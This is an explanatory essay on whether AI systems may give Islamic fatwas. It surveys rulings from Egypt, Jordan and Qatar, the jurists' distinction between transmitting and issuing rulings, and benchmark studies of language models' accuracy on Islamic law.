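Muslim institutions have said more about fatwas than about any other decision that people might leave to AI. People act on fatwas even though they aren't binding, so a fatwa by a machine can do harm, though it may seem less dangerous than a refused loan. For example, a husband may move out after reading an AI-generated fatwa that says his angry words ended his marriage.

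In *Resolving Family Issues*, Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir ‘Ayyad, calls a fatwa a trust that belongs with those qualified to carry it. He cites Qur'an 4:58, the verse on which Ibn Taymiyya based his account of public office.

### What a mufti does

‘Ayyad divides the work into four stages, according to the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad. The mufti gets an accurate picture of the case, decides which legal category it belongs to, applies the ruling to the circumstances and considers the consequences of his answer. Suppose a woman with diabetes asks whether she may fast in Ramadan. The mufti can easily find the verse that excuses the sick, but it is harder to find out how ill she is and what her doctor advised, decide whether her illness is serious enough to excuse her, and think about what will happen if she follows the mufti's answer.

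The right answer to a question can depend on who asks it. In a hadith that Prothom Alo cites, an old man asked Muhammad whether he could kiss his wife while fasting, and Muhammad allowed it. When a young man asked the same question, Muhammad refused.

A mufti can also decline to answer. Sa'eid Farhan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the website of Jordan's fatwa office, points out that a mufti, a questioner and an incident may all be present without a ruling, because the matter needs more research or the mufti has good reason to stay silent. Prothom Alo tells the story of a man who travelled for six months to put a question to Malik, who replied that he didn't know. When the man asked what he should tell his people at home, Malik told him to say that Malik did not know.

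### Transmitting a ruling and issuing one

AbuTaleb and colleagues distinguish *ifta'*, issuing a fatwa, from *naql*, transmitting a ruling that jurists have already settled. Ifta' requires a qualified person's judgement, whereas even a child can do naql by reading from a book. For example, telling someone that the dawn prayer has two units is naql, but telling a husband whether he has divorced his wife is ifta', because the answer depends on what he said, what he meant and what state he was in.

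A conversation can move from transmitting a rule to judging a case without anybody noticing. A chatbot that tells the diabetic woman that sick people may postpone their fasts is transmitting a settled rule. If it adds that she need not fast tomorrow, it has judged her case. AbuTaleb and colleagues also count applying a general rule to personal circumstances as ifta'. But people mostly ask about a rule because of something in their own lives. If the chatbot only states the rule, the woman will probably apply it to herself, and she is no better qualified to do that than the chatbot.

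The comparison with a child also assumes a fixed text that anyone can check the reading against. A language model, however, composes its answer, and ‘Ayyad warns that it may combine opinions from different contexts into a conclusion no qualified scholar would endorse. Scholars of hadith expected a transmitter to be honest and accurate, so transmission had its own standards. A program that displays a named mufti's fatwa word for word meets those standards more easily than one that paraphrases ten fatwas together.

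### Weighing the benefits and harms

AbuTaleb and colleagues begin with the benefits of AI fatwas. The world's roughly 1.9 billion Muslims have too few scholars, especially where they are a minority. AI can adapt an answer to someone's school of law, country and level of knowledge, which a printed collection of fatwas cannot do. It can also search legal texts quickly and answer consistently where jurists agree.

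Against this, they cite tests from 2024 in which legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 34 per cent. They accept that newer models rarely invent references, but the remaining errors are harder for a layperson to notice, because a model may cite a real precedent that does not fit the case. AbuTaleb and colleagues add that AI cannot perceive a questioner's spiritual state, that its training data may pull Islamic law towards secular assumptions, and that it bypasses the *ijaza*, the credential by which scholars authorise their students.

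They then apply their five conditions for a proper weighing. Under the law's objectives, they conclude that sound guidance protects religion, while wider access to it is only an improvement. Under legal category, they find that AI can at most do naql. They add, from their review of the technology, that developers can update a model overnight and introduce errors without users' knowledge.

Their objection is broadest under the condition on consequences. They fear that people will stop seeking guidance from living scholars and that religious understanding will drift towards whatever view dominates online. They therefore invoke the principle of blocking the means to harm, even against systems that avoid major errors. Under the last condition, priorities, they argue that letting AI assist scholars without replacing them is a safer alternative.

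On this basis they recommend the following rules:

- AI may pass on basic, settled knowledge, but it may not issue fatwas independently, reason its way to new rulings or apply general rules to a particular person.
- Scholars may use it to find and organise texts, provided they do the analysis and reach the conclusions themselves.
- Teachers may use it for established rulings if scholars regularly review the content, a prominent notice explains that it is not religious guidance, and the system sends personal questions to a scholar.
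- Muslim organisations that use AI for religious purposes should have committees of scholars and technical experts test each tool, monitor it and approve any updates. They should also make clear which scholars are responsible.

### Is access only an embellishment?

The ban on independent fatwas depends heavily on how access to guidance is ranked. AbuTaleb and colleagues class it as an embellishment because a delayed fatwa may be inconvenient but rarely threatens a community's faith, whereas wrong guidance undermines religion itself. Religion is a necessity, so protecting it takes priority. Yet in their list of benefits they say that for many Muslims the practical alternative to AI is "a complete absence of guidance", which is much worse than a delay. They also argue as if access had to be either an embellishment or a necessity, and overlook the rank between them, needs. Having nobody to ask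 is a hardship, so access seems to belong in that rank.

Classical jurists took access to fatwas seriously. Al-Nawawi called giving fatwas a communal obligation, and Shafi'i jurists held that no place should be further from a mufti than the distance at which a traveller may shorten his prayers. The obligation does not prove that access ranks above an embellishment, since obligations can serve embellishments, as washing off filth before prayer does in al-Shatibi's scheme. But the rule about distance seems meant to spare people hardship.

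If access to guidance is a need, al-Shatibi's ranking still puts religion first, but a single wrong answer about ablutions doesn't destroy religion. Jurists would have to weigh how many people get guidance they would otherwise lack against how often it is wrong and how much the errors matter. For some questions, access might outweigh the errors if it is a need, but almost certainly not if it is only an embellishment.

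Access may even be a necessity for the most basic questions, since a convert who cannot find out how to pray cannot perform a daily duty. But naql is enough for him, and AbuTaleb and colleagues already allow it. Al-Nawawi, following Ibn al-Salah (died 1245), concluded that a person who can find neither a mufti nor anyone to transmit the ruling, at home or elsewhere, has no obligation in the matter, and that God will not punish him for what he does. A lack of guidance is therefore less dangerous to his soul than it first appears. Al-Nawawi also treats a transmitter as an acceptable substitute for an absent mufti, which helps the case for machines that pass on settled rulings.

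A complete lack of guidance must also be fairly rare among people who could use AI, because anyone who can open a chatbot can usually write to a fatwa office. iAfrica reports that FatwaPro, an app Egypt's Dar al-Ifta launched in 2022 that particularly serves Muslims in Western countries, has handled more than 6,700 inquiries. Its muftis issued nearly 3,500 fatwas in 2024, mainly in English and French. These numbers are small for a worldwide service, so people probably lack a mufti with time to answer.

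That kind of need is strongest when waiting would do harm, as when a man feels faint on a Ramadan afternoon and needs to know whether he may drink. A man who is unsure whether he has divorced his wife can usually wait for an answer, and a wrong one may end his marriage.

Urgency does not excuse a careless answer, however. In another hadith that Prothom Alo recounts, a traveller with a head wound needed a ritual bath and asked his companions whether he could use *tayammum*, purification with dust, instead. They said no, because he could use water. He bathed and died. Muhammad said they had killed him, and asked why they had not inquired when they did not know. A program could have told the traveller the settled rule that a person whom water would injure may use dust. Ranking access as a need supports using a machine for quick answers like this, but it gives much weaker support to letting one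 rule on divorces.

### Egypt, Jordan and Qatar

In September 2025 ‘Ayyad answered someone who often turned to AI applications for rulings. In the English version of his reply, *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, he calls AI permissible in principle, with the ruling on each use depending on its purpose, but forbids relying on it to obtain a fatwa. He argues that the answers may be wrong or contradict established rulings, and that they are not based on a sound method. He adds that rulings based on custom must change when the custom does. In the Arabic original (Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, no. 8784, 22 September), he says that no program matches a mufti's flexibility "until now", so he may have left room for a different answer later.

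By 27 January 2026 he had also ruled on interpreting the Qur'an. iAfrica says he banned using AI for this, but the text quoted by Masrawy, another Egyptian news site, is narrower. It forbids "total" reliance on applications such as ChatGPT and tells people not to take the Qur'an's meanings from them independently, but to consult recognised commentaries or qualified scholars. When Dar al-Ifta repeated the ruling in August, it accepted that AI could help people find some general information, according to Sada El-Balad. In November Youm7 reported that Dar al-Ifta still rejected the use of AI for interpretation and fatwas.

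Farhan takes a similar view in Jordan, though his article carries a notice that it reflects his own opinion. He allows a mufti to use AI to draft fatwas, search the opinions of different schools and find similar cases, as long as the mufti still works directly with the primary sources. He acknowledges disagreement about replacing the mufti altogether, and he sees three obstacles to it: a mufti must be a trustworthy mukallaf, he must understand people's customs, and his fear of God brings him divine help.

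Qatar has gone further in practice. At a forum in Doha on 8 July 2026, Jassim al-Ali of the Ministry of Endowments and Islamic Affairs described Fatwa Chat, a service connected to the Islamweb website. People can write to it in their own dialect on WhatsApp or Telegram, and it searches more than 400,000 verified fatwas by meaning as well as wording. It refers new and complex questions to human muftis. The ministry runs the service with Fanar, Qatar's national AI project.

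The table compares who decides under each approach. The last column is partly an inference from the rules on responsibility, because the three officials do not state it explicitly.

| Approach | What AI may do | Who decides | Who answers for an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt (‘Ayyad) | Help people find sources and general information | The mufti | The mufti for his own fatwa; a person who relies on a chatbot anyway answers at least for that choice |
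| Jordan (Farhan) | Help the mufti search and draft | The mufti | The mufti |
| Qatar (Fatwa Chat) | Match a question to an existing fatwa, or refer it | A mufti decided the earlier case, the software decides whether it fits, and a mufti decides referred cases | The mufti for the fatwa he wrote; probably the ministry for a wrong match |

Fatwa Chat does part of a mufti's work when it matches a new question to an old one, although it looks like naql because muftis wrote the answers. The matching also determines, in effect, which questions are new enough to need a human being. If the software matches an unusual divorce to an answer about an ordinary one, no mufti will see the case. An old fatwa may also depend on a custom that has since changed, which is one of ‘Ayyad's objections to AI.

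Al-Ali claimed a user satisfaction rate of 99 per cent. This is the service's own figure, and it measures whether people liked the answers. A man could be satisfied with a wrong answer, for example if the service told him that his marriage was intact when it was not. To be properly accountable for the matches, the ministry would need muftis to check a sample of them, including some that the software did not refer to a mufti. It would also need a way to correct mistakes, which should be easier on WhatsApp than on an anonymous website.

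Governments' interest in such systems has varied. CSIS's *Chat GPMufti* reports that the United Arab Emirates dropped its Virtual Ifta programme within two years, and that Egypt itself announced a project for an AI-enhanced fatwa system in January 2020. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's 2025 resolution does not mention fatwas, so a supporter of Fatwa Chat can cite its general permission and an opponent can reply that the permission doesn't cover fatwas.

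### How accurate are the answers?

Omar Amer, a master's student at the Franco-Arab University of Africa in Mali, put 30 questions to models including ChatGPT and Bard and compared their answers with reliable sources. According to Prothom Alo, most of the answers were incomplete or wrong. One model's answer was that a Muslim man may not marry a Jewish or Christian woman, although Qur'an 5:5 permits it. Another's was that the dawn prayer is invalid if it includes the *qunut*, a supplication that Malikis and Shafi'is recommend. ChatGPT's answer that interest remains forbidden when software sets the rate was correct. Google renamed Bard in early 2024, so the study is now mostly of historical interest.

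Later tests are larger. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) asked models for the rulings of each of the four Sunni schools, in Arabic and English, and measured whether they abstained when they should. GPT-4o was the most accurate, but Gemini and Fanar were better at abstaining. All the models did worse in Arabic, the language of most of the sources.

*IslamicLegalBench* (2026) tested nine models on legal writing from several schools, spanning 1,200 years. The best model answered 67.65 per cent of the questions correctly and hallucinated in 21.25 per cent of its answers, while several scored below 35 per cent. Showing the models a few worked examples improved only two of them by more than one percentage point. The test also included questions with false premises, and models that accepted more of these tended to do worse overall (a correlation of −0.87). This matters for fatwas because people often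 misunderstand the law they are asking about. For example, a husband who asks how to divorce his wife because she is Christian needs to hear that he doesn't have to.

Multiple-choice scores look much better. In *IslamicMMLU* (2026), GPT-5 scored between 76.1 and 100 per cent on twelve measures, compared with 15.5 to 63.3 per cent for GPT-3.5-turbo. On one measure, though, GPT-5 was less than six points ahead of GPT-4. Choosing an answer from a list is also easier than answering a worried person who has left out an important fact.

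*AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) compared six systems and found that their writing was better than their citations. ChatGPT received 4.7 for fluency, apparently out of five, but 3.0 for its citations. Gemini had the highest citation score, 3.8. A reader who judges an answer by its fluency will therefore often trust it too much.

Questions with fixed rules suit machines better. AlDahoul (2025), in *Benchmarking the Legal Reasoning of LLMs in Arabic Islamic Inheritance Cases*, had three models vote on how to divide an estate and reached up to 92.7 per cent accuracy, which would still give some families the wrong shares. Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues (2026), in *Fanar-Sadiq*, describe a system that leaves inheritance and zakat sums to ordinary calculators, with separate branches for the schools of law. It looks up verses exactly and checks quotations against the text. For other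 legal questions, it retrieves and cites sources. According to *Fanar 2.0* (2026), a classifier first sorts each question into one of nine types, so a mistake then can send a question to the wrong tool. It is not clear whether Fatwa Chat uses the same system.

*IslamicTurathBench* (2026) has a useful design for judging such services because it tests Fanar-Sadiq and another Islamic system as users would encounter them, with their search tools working. It tested ten systems between December 2025 and March 2026 and does not claim to rank them permanently. Developers have since released stronger models, so the scores probably understate what the best systems can do now. To compare these systems with muftis, a jurist would also need to know how often muftis get the same questions wrong.

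### Which objections would better accuracy remove?

If a model gave correct rulings, cited them properly, recognised disagreements between the schools and admitted when it did not know, most of ‘Ayyad's reasons in the fatwa of September 2025 would no longer apply. The same is true of AbuTaleb and colleagues' concern about precedents that don't fit, and of part of Farhan's objection about custom. A program can ask where somebody lives and what people do there, just as a mufti in Amman would have to ask a caller from Lagos.

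Knowing the questioner is a harder case. The two men who asked about kissing differed in age, which a chatbot can ask about, but it cannot tell from a wife's hesitation that she is afraid of her husband. A mufti who answers written questions through an app cannot hear her hesitate either, so the objection also applies to some human fatwas.

Farhan's requirement that a mufti be a mukallaf would still apply even if the machine never made a mistake. So would AbuTaleb and colleagues' demand for accountable authorship. Prothom Alo argues that even a completely correct answer from a machine would not be a fatwa, because a fatwa has to fit the general rule to a particular person. This reason is weak, since a completely correct answer would already fit the person. A more convincing reason is that nobody has taken responsibility for the answer.

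A mufti could take responsibility for some answers in advance. Suppose Qatar's ministry put a named mufti in charge of all its stored fatwas on ablution, with the power to correct or withdraw any of them. He could defend the rule that sleep breaks ablution without knowing who would read it, but he could not defend a ruling on a divorce he had never heard about, because his reasons would have to include what the husband said and meant. The distinction between naql and ifta' therefore makes good sense as one between answers a mufti can take responsibility for in advance and answers that require him to know the case.

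The spiritual objection does not depend on accuracy either. A believer who agrees with Farhan that God guides a pious mufti has a reason to prefer the mufti to a machine that makes fewer errors, though no test could show that she is right. AbuTaleb and colleagues fear that people will stop going to scholars, and this concern would become more serious as the machines improved, because a chatbot that was usually right and available at any hour would give people less reason to visit a scholar. They note that the printing press, the internet and online fatwa collections had already disrupted the relationship between scholars and the people who consult them.
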